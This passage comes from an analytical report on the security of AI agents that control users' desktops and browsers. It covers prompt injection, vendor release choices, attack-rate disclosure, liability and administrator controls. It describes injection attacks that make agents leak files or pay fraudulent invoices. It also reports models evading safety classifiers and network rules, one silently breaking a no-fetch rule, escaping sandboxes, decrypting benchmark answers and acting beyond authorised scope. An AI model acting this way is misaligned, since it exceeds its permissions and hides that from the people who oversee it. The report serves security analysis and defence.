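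The guarantee also assumes that trusted sources stay trustworthy. Seip and colleagues exclude attacks on approved sites, and untrusted content masking makes much the same assumption about site owners. The tests treat GitHub as an authority on software, even though anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. A company that set up such an agent would have to make many similar decisions about which sources to trust, and one overly permissive decision could undo much of the protection that masking provides.

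For some tasks, no independent source exists. The researchers give the example of a request to find and buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, when the seller's description is the only source for whether it does. The bookkeeper has the same difficulty with new suppliers. The agent could check the bank account number on an existing supplier's invoice against the company's own records, but the company has no such record when a new supplier sends its first invoice, so somebody still has to phone the supplier.

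## Why has security practice lagged behind capability?

Most of the advice that would protect users of these agents is old. Saltzer and Schroeder described least privilege in 1975, and Anthropic recommended running computer use in a separate virtual machine long before it offered computer use on customers' own desktops. A lack of knowledge therefore explains little of the gap. Critics mostly blame commercial pressure, while vendors say the problem is hard. Missing standards, and rules that leave customers to bear the losses, probably contribute too.

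### Commercial pressure

In September 2025, Anthropic let Claude create spreadsheets and other files by running code on a server with limited internet access. Anthropic warned that hidden instructions could make Claude leak data, and recommended that users monitor Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, called this "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users", but added in the same sentence, "I'm not sure what more they can do!" The next day, Underhill (2025), in *New Claude Feature Turns Into a Hacker’s Playground*, cited the criticism without that qualification and accused the industry of a "ship first, secure later" mentality.

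Anthropic advised Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (January 2026) objected, as PromptArmor did, that it isn't fair to ask this of people who don't program, though he also credited Anthropic with honest warnings.

Even an expert may see no sign of an attack. In Zenity's test, Comet stole files and still gave the expected reply about a meeting. Anthropic came close to accepting the objection in May 2026, when it wrote that the strength of an agent's isolation should match the user's ability to supervise it.

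Vendors respond that they disclose the risk and widen access in stages. Computer use was a developer feature for 17 months before it reached customers' desktops, and on business plans it stays off until the organisation's owner turns it on. But Cowork opened to Max subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, on 12 January and to Pro subscribers, who pay $20, on 16 January. Four days is too short to learn much about security, and people on the more expensive plan aren't necessarily better at recognising an attack.

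Willison predicted in January that Google and OpenAI would release similar products, and both had put agents on users' Macs by November. Competition could explain this, but so could a shared belief that customers want the feature. Anthropic's own explanation is that the benefits lost by not deploying agents grow as they take on work that once needed a person or a team. It says it would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

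Commercial pressure helps explain why companies release products with known gaps, but not why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 while expanding desktop control. That difference in treatment has more to do with which risks companies' release policies cover.

### The argument for releasing early

Anthropic has also defended early release on safety grounds. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, published in October 2024, argued roughly as follows:

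1. Computer use mainly helps a model apply skills it already has, so the immediate concern is present-day harm.
2. Future models may be dangerous enough to need much stronger safeguards, and computer use could make those dangers worse.
3. It is therefore better to introduce computer use while models are weaker, and deal with the safety problems before the stakes are too high.

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 14.9% on OSWorld, compared with 70 to 75% for people. It needed only AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards, a low level on Anthropic's scale. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* lists tests by American and British government institutes before the release, but no restrictions on who could use the model.

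Later events support part of this argument. Martin's attack in the first month wiped a test container instead of somebody's laptop. Release also produced information that would have been hard to get in a laboratory. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and outside researchers found the flaws in its start-up process and the way files could leave Cowork. Anthropic fixed those problems, and its newer models resist injection much better.

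But the argument works only if the company applies what it learns before it expands access. Anthropic already knew in 2024 that the agent should be kept on a separate machine, one of the most useful lessons, but it set that lesson aside when it brought computer use to customers' desktops.

Early agents were also a poor guide to later risks, because many attacks failed only when the agent was too incompetent to carry them out, as in RedTeamCUA. Developers can no longer count on incompetence to stop attacks.

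By Anthropic's own measure, the low-stakes period has since ended. Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Opus 5 because it treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Customers can now use models of this generation on office desktops.

Nobody can tell whether a later release would have gone better. Other companies might have released their agents anyway, with less public testing to learn from. Anthropic did learn a lot from releasing early, but that didn't ensure it would limit access to match what it had learned.

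### If prompt injection is never fully solved

On 22 December 2025, two months after it launched Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to online scams, and that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees "challenging". Researchers had reached a similar view from experience. Fox News reported that demonstrations within hours of the launch showed that a few words in a Google Doc could change how Atlas behaved. Fortune noted similar attacks that used clipboard links.

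This is a good explanation of why attackers can still fool the models. But it doesn't explain why a fooled model can open the user's mailbox, since developers can limit an agent's access without solving prompt injection.

OpenAI responded by investing in automated attackers and faster fixes, to make attacks more expensive to develop. That makes sense against criminals who want cheap attacks that work on many people. But if training can't remove the risk, a company should also spend heavily on limits that still work after the model fails. Anthropic reached this conclusion in May 2026, when it advised developers to contain the agent first and steer the model's behaviour second.

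OpenAI likewise advised Atlas users to work without logins where possible, sign in only to the sites a task needs, and give narrow instructions instead of "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". These are sensible ways to limit the potential damage, but they were recommendations that users had to remember for each task.

An unsolved security problem isn't enough reason to withhold a product. People still use email, even though scammers use it too. OpenAI hopes that users will eventually trust its agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". But companies limit what even trusted colleagues can do. For example, a bookkeeper may be able to enter bills, while a manager has to approve the payments.

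The comparison with scams also understates how many agents one attack can reach. A con artist usually has to persuade each victim, but according to Anthropic, a single injection in a public page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. If some of these attacks will always succeed, the decision to release an agent should depend heavily on how much harm a fooled agent could do.

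### More capable agents and riskier habits

Security teams also have to deal with agents that find new ways to complete a task. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code to investigate an unwanted scrollbar in one of his programs. He returned to find browser windows opening on his machine.

Claude hadn't been given any browser tools. When macOS blocked one way of identifying a window, Claude wrote code that found the window another way and took a picture of it. Before the eventual two-line fix, it also changed the program's templates to trigger a keyboard shortcut and built a small web server to collect measurements from the page.

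Nothing went wrong, but a list of the agent's official tools would have given Willison a poor idea of what it could do. He thinks a smarter model may be less likely to follow malicious instructions, but could do far more damage if it did.

Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found related behaviour. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company, the model tried to get around a safety classifier or network restriction, generally to finish the user's task. In one case, its instructions prohibited fetching web pages from the command line. The model wrote a justification for why the rule didn't apply, fetched a page anyway, and didn't tell the user.

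Growing capability therefore makes security harder to keep up to date. It is also a reason to put limits outside the model, where a better argument or a cleverer workaround is less likely to change them.

Willison was running Claude outside a sandbox when this happened, which he admits is a bad idea. He and the security researcher Johann Rehberger call the wider pattern the *normalization of deviance*, in which people get used to a dangerous practice because it hasn't yet caused a disaster. Willison fears something comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and says it is hard to get people to take prompt injection seriously before a high-profile incident.

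This explanation fits users' behaviour, since many have switched off permission checks in Claude Code. It explains the vendors' choices less well, because vendors run thousands of attacks on their own products and know that many succeed, even though few customers have reported losses.

### What the companies disclose

Customers would find it easier to demand secure agents if they could compare them. VentureBeat's comparison from spring 2026 shows how uneven the published evidence was, though the companies have since added to it:

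| Company | Disclosure in spring 2026 | Added by the end of summer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attack success rates for connectors and other tools, coding, screen control and browsers | New results for Opus 5 and a benchmark shared with other developers |
| OpenAI | One score, for known attacks on connectors | Average rates for indirect attacks on three GPT-5.6 models |
| Google | A claim of increased resistance, without a rate | A result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Anthropic's report, not directly comparable with the others |
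| Meta | Rates for its Llama protection software | A result for Muse Spark, also in Anthropic's report |

Meta's software reduced successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. This result shows how well an add-on protects an agent in a public test, but it provides little evidence about the security of Meta's own consumer products. According to an earlier VentureBeat comparison, Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model but reported only improvements over older models. Without a starting rate, a customer can't tell whether a large improvement leaves a small risk.

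OpenAI's single score, which VentureBeat describes as the inverse of an attack success rate, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteenfold. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI didn't call the change a step backwards, while Anthropic did say that Opus 4.8 performed worse than Opus 4.7 in coding.

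OpenAI disclosed more on 3 August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates were a clear improvement on one score for connectors.

But the new figures also show that two tests may disagree widely. In OpenAI's test, Luna was the most resistant of the three models and Sol the least. In the benchmark that Anthropic published, the order was reversed, and attackers succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol within 15 attempts.

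Even a detailed report may not describe the product a customer receives. VentureBeat notes that developers who build on the Opus 4.8 API get the model without the safeguards Anthropic used to get its best browser results. It advises buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested.

Poor disclosure probably reduces the pressure on vendors, since customers can't easily reward the safer product. But it can't be the main cause of the gap, because Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures and still offers screen control that bypasses Cowork's folder limits.

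### Safety frameworks and standards

The large AI companies have frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what protections those capabilities require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addresses what the company calls "the most serious, catastrophic risks", such as help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

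None of these thresholds covers the hijacking of a customer's agent. Anthropic reports prompt injection in a separate part of the Opus 5 system card, without setting an attack success rate that would prevent release. This goes back to the first version of computer use, which the *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* put at ASL-2 because Anthropic found no signs of catastrophic risk.

Other companies make a similar distinction. VentureBeat found that Google's framework did not include prompt injection among its capability domains. OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring for GPT-6 Astra because the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws. It also reports that Astra is more robust to jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. Jailbreaks are a different problem from prompt injection, in which a stranger can take control of a user's agent through something like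 an email.

Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own screen test. The company published the result and released the model. If it had an internal limit for hijacking, the limit was loose enough to allow such a large increase in vulnerability.

A framework for catastrophes can reasonably leave these attacks out, since it may lose its focus if it also has to cover stolen email. But an attacker who hijacks a very capable agent may be able to use its skills as well as its user's accounts, so the two kinds of risk become harder to separate as models improve.

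Public standards could fill some of the gap. In May 2026, VentureBeat found no industry standard for measuring prompt injection. The same month, Anthropic called for shared benchmarks, disclosure norms, common identity standards and tests across vendors. It pointed readers to three efforts:

- **NIST's project on agent identity and authorization.** NIST is the American government's standards institute. Its project concerns how systems should identify agents and decide what they may do.
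- **Guidance from six government agencies.** Australia's cyber security centre led this work, with partners including the American agency CISA and Britain's NCSC. It advises organisations on adopting agentic AI, but such guidance doesn't oblige a vendor to change its product.
- **ISO/IEC 42001.** This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI. Certification may show that a vendor has a process for handling risks, but it isn't a measure of how often its agent obeys a malicious invoice.

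Agent identity is the issue most relevant to the bookkeeper's problem. If her bank could distinguish the agent from her, it could let the agent view invoices but block it from approving payments. Anthropic says it is unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and expects the answer may be a mixture.

As a partial solution, Cowork's original virtual machine received a limited token for each session, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's own login. The token doesn't help when the agent clicks inside a banking page where the bookkeeper is already signed in. Solving that would require the bank, the maker of the browser or operating system, and the agent's developer to each make changes.

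### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

Who bears the loss when someone hijacks an agent depends mostly on payment and product laws written without these agents in mind. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. But it excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the means of access, unless the customer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear how this exclusion would apply if a customer let an agent use a signed-in account and a stranger then hijacked the agent.

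The bookkeeper's company couldn't rely on Regulation E anyway, because it covers only accounts for personal or household use. American states apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code to many business transfers. Under Article 4A, the customer usually bears the loss if the bank and customer agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

An exception applies if the customer can prove that the payment order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through the customer's own systems. That would be hard to prove here, since the order came from the bookkeeper's computer, through her open session.

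Recovering the money from the agent's vendor could be difficult too. Software contracts commonly disclaim warranties and cap damages, though consumer law may override some of those terms. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes software developers liable, without proof of negligence, when a defective product causes injury, property damage, or the loss of data that isn't used professionally. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a payment to a thief.

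The companies that design these agents may avoid much of the cost when a customer loses money. In economic theory, companies in that position spend too little on prevention. There is little direct evidence that this has happened, because few losses have been confirmed. Reputational damage also costs vendors money, which gives them some reason to spend on prevention. But if losses become common, customers will have a strong reason to ask for different contracts or laws.

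### How far practice has caught up

As of late 2026, security lags behind capability in some areas but not all. The best models resist most known prompt injections, coding agents can run in well-tested sandboxes with an automatic check on risky actions, and developers have started to use a shared benchmark.

Security is much further behind for agents that control a real, logged-in desktop. The agent still has the user's access to every approved program, and the user has to decide which files to close and which actions look suspicious. The published screen tests are small. Banks and other online services generally have no reliable way to identify the agent.

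Vendors have made the most progress where they could act alone without making the product less useful, such as in training, filters and sandboxes for code. Separate accounts are less convenient, so vendors have largely left them to customers. Agent identity requires many companies to cooperate, which takes time even if they all want it.

Some delays are harder to excuse. Anthropic still hadn't patched the forged-click flaw in its Chrome extension nearly eight weeks after Manifold reported it, although Manifold had proposed a one-line fix that required no new standard or help from another company.

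## What would need to be true before a lab releases such a system widely?

A lab could wait until it can guarantee, by design, that a stranger's text can't control the agent. It could release the agent in stages, with limits and monitoring. Or it could release it with clear warnings and let customers decide. Few people or companies in this debate hold any of these positions without qualification, and Anthropic acts on the last two at once.

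### Waiting for guarantees

The argument for waiting is that every other defence only makes a successful attack less likely. A filter that stops 99% of attacks will stop fewer once attackers have practised on it. But if the model that plans the work never receives the invoice, no instructions in the invoice can reach it. Waiting also protects people who never chose to use an agent, such as the suppliers and colleagues whose messages are on the bookkeeper's screen.

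David C of the NCSC comes close to this position when he advises developers to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. Meta's Rule of Two has a similar effect, because a logged-in desktop has all three properties that Meta says an unsupervised agent shouldn't combine. Both would still allow some releases, because David C leaves the judgement about risk to the developer and Meta accepts human supervision.

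Waiting for a design with security guarantees has a drawback, because the prototypes still finish far less ordinary work than unprotected agents. A lab would also need other evidence before a wide release, since the guarantees don't cover the agent's own mistakes.

### Releasing in stages

Anthropic argues for releasing such systems in stages. It accepts that some risk will always remain, but says a useful capability can justify deployment when something other than the model, such as control over the agent's environment, limits the damage. On this view, a lab can release an agent that can still be fooled if it knows how bad the result could be and widens access as safeguards improve.

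A staged release also produces evidence that laboratory tests can't. But it protects people only if the lab has a rule for when to move to the next stage. Otherwise, it only delays the full release. Anthropic has never said what attack success rate would stop it from releasing an agent to customers.

### Letting users judge

Anthropic's help page for computer use relies mostly on disclosure. It says no safeguards are perfect and tells users to start with programs they trust and monitor Claude's work. Anthropic says it released the feature early because "it's the kind of capability that gets better with real usage".

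The best argument for this position is that customers know things about their own risks that the lab doesn't. A student with a spare laptop faces very different risks from a hospital with patient records, and one rule for both would be too strict for the student or too loose for the hospital.

Anthropic went further on 24 November 2026 with a related feature. According to Mynavi News' *Claudeで作ったツールをWindows・Macアプリに 無料プランも対象、ファイル操作も可能* (2026), customers on every plan, including the free one, can now install small programs that Claude has written for them. If the user grants "full computer access", such a program can read, change and delete files and run other programs without asking each time. Anthropic doesn't review the programs first, and it advises users to grant full access only if they trust everyone who helped make the program. Updating the program triggers a new permission request,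 but any code it loads from an outside website may change without one.

The warnings are hard to follow in practice. Anthropic strongly advises against letting computer use handle financial accounts, legal documents, or any program that contains other people's personal information. Taken literally, that rules out mail and chat, and probably the bookkeeper's accounting program. She can accept a risk to herself, but the suppliers whose information is in that program haven't agreed to any risk.

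### How many hijacked agents to expect

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Let *N* be the number of sessions a day, *q* the share that meet an injection, and *p* the share of those in which it succeeds. The expected number of hijacked agents a day is

*N* × *q* × *p*.

Suppose there are a million sessions a day and one in 10,000 encounters a prompt injection, which makes 100 injections a day. If 1% of them succeed, attackers hijack one agent a day. If 0.1% succeed, they hijack one every ten days.

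These inputs are illustrative but not unrealistic. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, about one in 10,000 sessions that each read a dozen random pages would encounter an injection, though hardly any of those injections were meant to hurt a user. In Anthropic's screen test, 0.25% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards, which is between the two success rates above.

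The expected loss also depends on the blast radius. Suppose that cleaning up a spoiled draft bill costs $50 and a fraudulent payment costs $50,000. The expected loss per day is then at most:

| Injections that succeed | Hijacked agents per day | Agent can only draft bills | Agent can reach the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | $50 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | $5 | $5,000 |

Making the agent ten times harder to fool cuts the loss tenfold, but giving it a login that can only create drafts cuts the loss 1,000-fold, even if the model doesn't improve.

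A cap is also easier to check than a very low rate. An administrator can check in an afternoon what a login is allowed to do. To match the draft-only login through better resistance alone, the attack success rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.001%. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* independent attempts without a success, which is about 300,000 attempts for 0.001%. Anthropic's July browser test had 1,290 attempts, and they weren't independent because they were ten tries at each of 129 scenarios.

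The average also doesn't show how hijackings would be spread over time. One a day could mean one victim every day, or none for a year and then 365 in one afternoon. The second pattern is quite plausible, since customers share the same model and some attacks, such as Zenity's WhatsApp message, can spread between agents. A company that watched only its daily count would have no warning of such an attack.

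This calculation doesn't hold for targeted attacks. If a thief emails a malicious invoice to 1,000 companies that use agents to enter invoices, every session that handles the invoice will encounter an injection, instead of one in 10,000. At a 1% success rate, the thief can expect to hijack ten agents. The overall hijacking rate that day would still be only about 11 in a million sessions, so the system would look very safe in a report.

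A low average success rate is less reassuring for a company that a thief targets repeatedly. If the thief sends one company an invoice every week for a year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. The company's set-up might also be unusually easy to attack. In the one scenario where Shade succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, about one attempt in 13 worked. At that rate, 52 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

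An agent can make mistakes in any session, even without an attacker. If one session in 100,000 went seriously beyond what the user asked for, a million sessions a day would produce ten such cases, compared with one hijacking in the first example.

### What administrators could control from November

Computer use reached organisations on 20 November 2026 with controls that individual subscribers had never had. According to Faisal, the owner who turns it on can limit it to certain roles on Enterprise plans, but on Team plans it applies to everyone. Administrators can list the programs that Claude may or may not use, for example to block a password manager. They can also disable the feature on particular machines through device-management software. Employees still have to approve each program, according to Menow's *Claude peut cliquer dans vos logiciels*.

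Anthropic excluded some customers from the beta, including those that use its set-up for American health data, those that manage their own encryption keys, and schools that use its student-data settings. This is a sensible way to stage a release because it keeps the agent away from some of the most sensitive data.

The controls have several gaps:

- **Other routes.** The program lists don't cover Claude in Chrome, websites or remote desktops. If an administrator blocks the accounting program, Claude may still be able to use its web version. Anthropic provides a separate list of allowed and blocked sites for the browser, so the administrator has to maintain both. A remote desktop is harder to deal with, because one approved window can display a whole second computer.
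- **Read-only folders.** Screen control bypasses this setting, as it does Cowork's other folder limits.
- **Local changes.** Anthropic says the device-management setting "isn't a lock against someone who can change the app or the computer's settings".
- **Screenshots.** According to Aubard (2026), in *Claude peut cliquer dans les applications du salarié*, the system that checks Claude's actions may keep a copy of the latest screenshot, on top of those saved with the conversation. The company therefore has new stores of confidential information to protect.

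On 1 December, Anthropic's merged chat and Cowork interface was due to become the default for Team organisations that hadn't opted out. Computer use requires that interface, but as Menow explains, the change doesn't turn computer use on.

OpenAI offers similar controls for Codex, some of them finer. *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that an administrator can block every program and website by default and then allow a few. Employees can't override these limits, and when two rules conflict, the block applies. The administrator can also allow a website but forbid uploads to it, which closes one way for data to get out, though the agent could presumably still type the data into a form. Administrators can prevent employees from enabling computer use on a locked Mac, but this doesn't turn it off for those who have already enabled it.

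A careful company can use all of these measures to limit the damage if something goes wrong. But it has to set them up itself, and a small firm with no IT department may turn the feature on without doing so.

### Seven conditions and how far products meet them

The three positions differ on how much evidence is enough, but they require much of the same evidence. The conditions below apply to an agent that works on customers' own logged-in desktops.

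| Condition | Evidence that would satisfy it | Met in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Published attack success rates for each surface | An adaptive attacker tests the product as customers receive it, in several hundred scenarios | Partly, by Anthropic |
| A cap on damage that doesn't depend on the model | A tester who takes over the agent can't exceed a stated loss | Only on separate machines with limited logins |
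| Irreversible actions controlled outside the model | The same tester can't pay, permanently delete or send anything without an approval that the agent can't give | For some connectors, not for the screen |
| Staying within the user's request | A low published rate of unauthorised actions in long, ordinary tasks | No |
| Logs, revocation and agent identity | The customer can trace and stop the agent, and other services can recognise it | Logs partly, revocation partly, identity no |
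| Outside testing | Independent testers choose the attacks and publish the results | Partly |
| Incident reporting | A public deadline for telling victims, and regular counts of incidents | No |

Anthropic comes closest to meeting the condition on attack success rates, but its screen test has only 14 scenarios. By the same rule of thumb, a tester would need about 300 independent scenarios without a successful attack to show a success rate below 1%. The attacker also needs to train against the current model with its safeguards on.

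A lab should test the same product that customers get. Anthropic's result of zero in the browser test came from auto mode, but according to Anthropic, most new Cowork tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval. Developers who use the API get classifiers that scan screenshots, but Anthropic's *Computer use tool* says they can ask to have these turned off, for instance when no one is there to answer the model's questions. An unattended agent may therefore have less protection than a supervised one.

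Results also go out of date. A new model can turn out easier to hijack, as Opus 4.8 did, and interfaces and tools change after release too, which is why Chen and colleagues treat maintenance as a separate stage of an agent's life. A published rate should therefore include a date and a model version.

**The damage an agent can do must stay below a stated limit.** The lab can test this without the model by giving a human tester the agent's mouse, keyboard and logins and measuring the most damage the tester can do. If that is below the limit, the agent's damage will be too, however badly the model behaves.

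A few products are built in a way that could pass. xAI's *Teams and enterprises* describes Grok Bot, a computer-use agent that gives each user a dedicated computer in the cloud. The cap still depends largely on how the customer decides employees will sign in to its systems from that computer. No product that works on the bookkeeper's own desktop can pass, because the tester would have access to her mailbox and, if she is signed in, the company's bank account.

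**Irreversible actions.** On Team and Enterprise plans, Cowork asks the user before a connector changes anything, and by default employees can't save a permanent approval. If a connector doesn't label its tools as read-only, Cowork treats all of them as able to make changes. This is a well-designed control because a missing label leads to an extra question instead of an unapproved action.

Software limits what Claude can do in some programs, such as the terminal, but there is no equivalent for actions on the screen, where a single click can approve a payment. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds or deleting files, but says this training isn't absolute and shouldn't replace blocking sensitive programs.

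The most reliable control on payments is probably at the bank. If a manager has to approve each payment from a different device, neither the agent nor the bookkeeper can complete it alone. Many companies already work this way, and they don't need the lab's help.

**Staying within the user's request.** Chen and colleagues propose that, besides finishing the task, an agent should keep to the user's constraints, respect the limits of its authority, and remain able to recover when it is uncertain. A lab could measure how often an agent does each of these on long tasks that involve no attacker. OSWorld 2.0 and OS-BLIND measure parts of this, but no vendor appears to publish such rates for a desktop product.

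Proving that serious failures are rare is expensive here too. Showing that fewer than one session in 100,000 involves a serious unauthorised action would take about 300,000 test sessions without one. At $72 each, which is what Opus 4.8 cost per workflow on OSWorld 2.0, those sessions would cost almost $22 million. This is a good reason to release in stages, since early customers' sessions can provide evidence that would be too expensive for a lab to gather through testing. The lab then needs those customers' permission to review their sessions, and a reliable way to spot unauthorised actions in them.

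More capable models don't necessarily make a safe release easier. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and one worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting round restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

**Logs, revocation and identity.** Companies on Anthropic's business plans can send Cowork's activity records to their own monitoring systems, but this doesn't cover the newly installable programs. Anthropic's Compliance API, which supplies audit records, shows when such a program starts but not what it does on the computer.

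An attack can look like ordinary use, so even a complete log is a poor way to detect one. The log still helps a company work out what it lost.

Revoking an agent's access works, but it can take time. Changes to computer-use settings may not reach every machine immediately, and a new network rule applies only to sessions started afterward. Late in 2026, Anthropic began letting administrators sign an employee out of Claude everywhere, though the employee can sign in again and some things continue after the sign-out. An injection may also survive in the agent's memory or in a saved file, which the agent reloads the next time it starts. A good test would be to hijack an agent on purpose, revoke its access, and check an hour later that nothing is still running and nothing harmful remains in storage.

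Identity is the furthest from being solved. When Claude works in a browser on the user's machine, even its network traffic looks to websites like the user's own.

**Outside testing.** Anthropic already relies on outsiders for its attacks and some of its tests, which is much better than doing all the testing itself. But Anthropic publishes most of the results and decides which products and settings are covered. Zenity and Manifold chose their own targets and found weaknesses that the benchmarks had missed. To meet this condition, a lab would give such researchers the desktop product before release and let them publish whatever they found.

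**Incident reporting.** An OpenAI model entered the Medicare statistics portal, and Australia learned of it twelve weeks later. OpenAI didn't know for much of that time, so a notification deadline has to come with monitoring that detects incidents. Anthropic has described several of its failures in useful detail, but it chose which ones to describe and when. Regularly publishing the number of confirmed hijackings, even when it is zero, would also show how common these attacks are.

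Some conditions are more urgent than others. If the damage from an attack is capped and irreversible actions need outside approval, a lab can tolerate a higher attack success rate and learn the rest from early customers. Without either safeguard, the rate has to be extremely low, probably lower than any test could confirm.

### Two models that companies held back

Labs sometimes decide against a release. Anthropic didn't release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great. It expected a broader release of similar models to become appropriate once "defenders harden critical systems" and safeguards matured. This wording suggests that Anthropic worried more about what the model could do to other people's systems than about a stranger hijacking a customer's agent.

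After a short wait, according to its release notes, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a model of the same class that it said it had made safe for general use. Three days later it suspended access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and it restored both on 1 July. Anthropic gives no reason for the suspension in the notes, so it isn't evidence about hijacking. But it shows that a lab can withdraw a hosted model at short notice, which supports releasing in stages, although withdrawal can't bring back money or data that customers have already lost.

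In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Staying within scope is the fourth condition in the table, and OpenAI apparently treated the model's failure to meet it as a reason not to release.

Releasing computer use to organisations looks inconsistent with these two cases. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it couldn't limit the damage enough. The damage an agent can do on an employee's desktop depends on what the employee has open, and Anthropic left customers to limit it. The likely reason is that a misused Mythos Preview might have harmed critical systems, while a hijacked office agent would usually harm one company. But a single injection can reach many companies at once, so the difference in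 scale may be smaller than it looks.

None of these decisions appears to have depended on an attack success rate. If Anthropic had published a limit on that rate before it tested Opus 4.8, customers could have seen whether the model met it.
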